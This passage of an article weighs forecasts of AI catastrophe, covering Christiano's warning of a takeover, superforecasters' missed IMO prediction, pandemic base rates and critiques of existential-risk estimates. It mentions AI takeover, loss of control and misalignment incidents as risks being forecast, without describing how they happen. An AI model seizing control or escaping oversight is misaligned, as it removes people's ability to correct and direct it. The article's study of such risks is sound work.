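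According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in November that there was "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He gave no probability, and "high" might have meant 20 per cent or 80, so if 2029 ends without a takeover, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was. A takeover also needn't kill anyone, so his statement can't be compared directly with forecasts of deaths.

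Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. All of these people are serious and have relevant knowledge, but there are only a handful of them and their views became news partly because they were alarming, so we shouldn't treat them as a sample of expert opinion.

### Whose record can be checked

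The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to develop AIRO, made forecasting more accountable by having people state a precise outcome and a deadline, and waiting to see who was right. Harford points out that this isn't much use for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score one that came true.

We can check forecasts about AI's abilities against what happened. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. AI reached that standard in 2025. This bad miss is a reason to give their low estimates of catastrophe somewhat less weight, since the 2026 panel thought faster progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050. But the superforecasters could still be right that AI won't kill 800 million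 people, even though they underestimated how quickly it would learn mathematics.

Other surveys cover real-world effects as well as abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks for AI research and the rest covered matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and company revenue. Most of the forecasters came through one organisation's newsletter and social media posts, and they tended to be early in their careers and to expect a high risk of catastrophe. A good score would therefore be some evidence that worried people can predict AI well, but it wouldn't show whether their worry is justified.

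Dangers with a long history are easier to forecast. In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024), a group of skilled forecasters, counted four natural pandemics in the previous century that had each killed more than a million people. At that rate, the chance of another within ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 per cent. The forecasters' own estimates ranged from 10 to 30 per cent and averaged 22. These estimates differed by a factor of three, compared with about 170 in the adversarial collaboration, probably because the forecasters could all start from the same four cases.

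In an essay they republished in October 2026, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI have no such foundation and don't come from any validated method. They think governments shouldn't impose costly policies based on numbers that nobody can justify to the public. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the expert panel. The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further, writing in The Irish Times that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", but suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

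Forecasts of smaller disasters can partly test forecasts of larger ones. AIRO's models forecast cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and incidents of misalignment at several levels of severity, with the earliest deadlines at six months. Within a few years there should be enough results to see whether the models, or the people who answer similar questions, forecast too much harm or too little. Someone who had repeatedly predicted too few incidents that kill 50 people would deserve less trust about incidents that kill millions. This inference gets weaker as the disasters get larger, because a forecaster who is good at predicting how often accidents start can still be bad at predicting how far they will spread.
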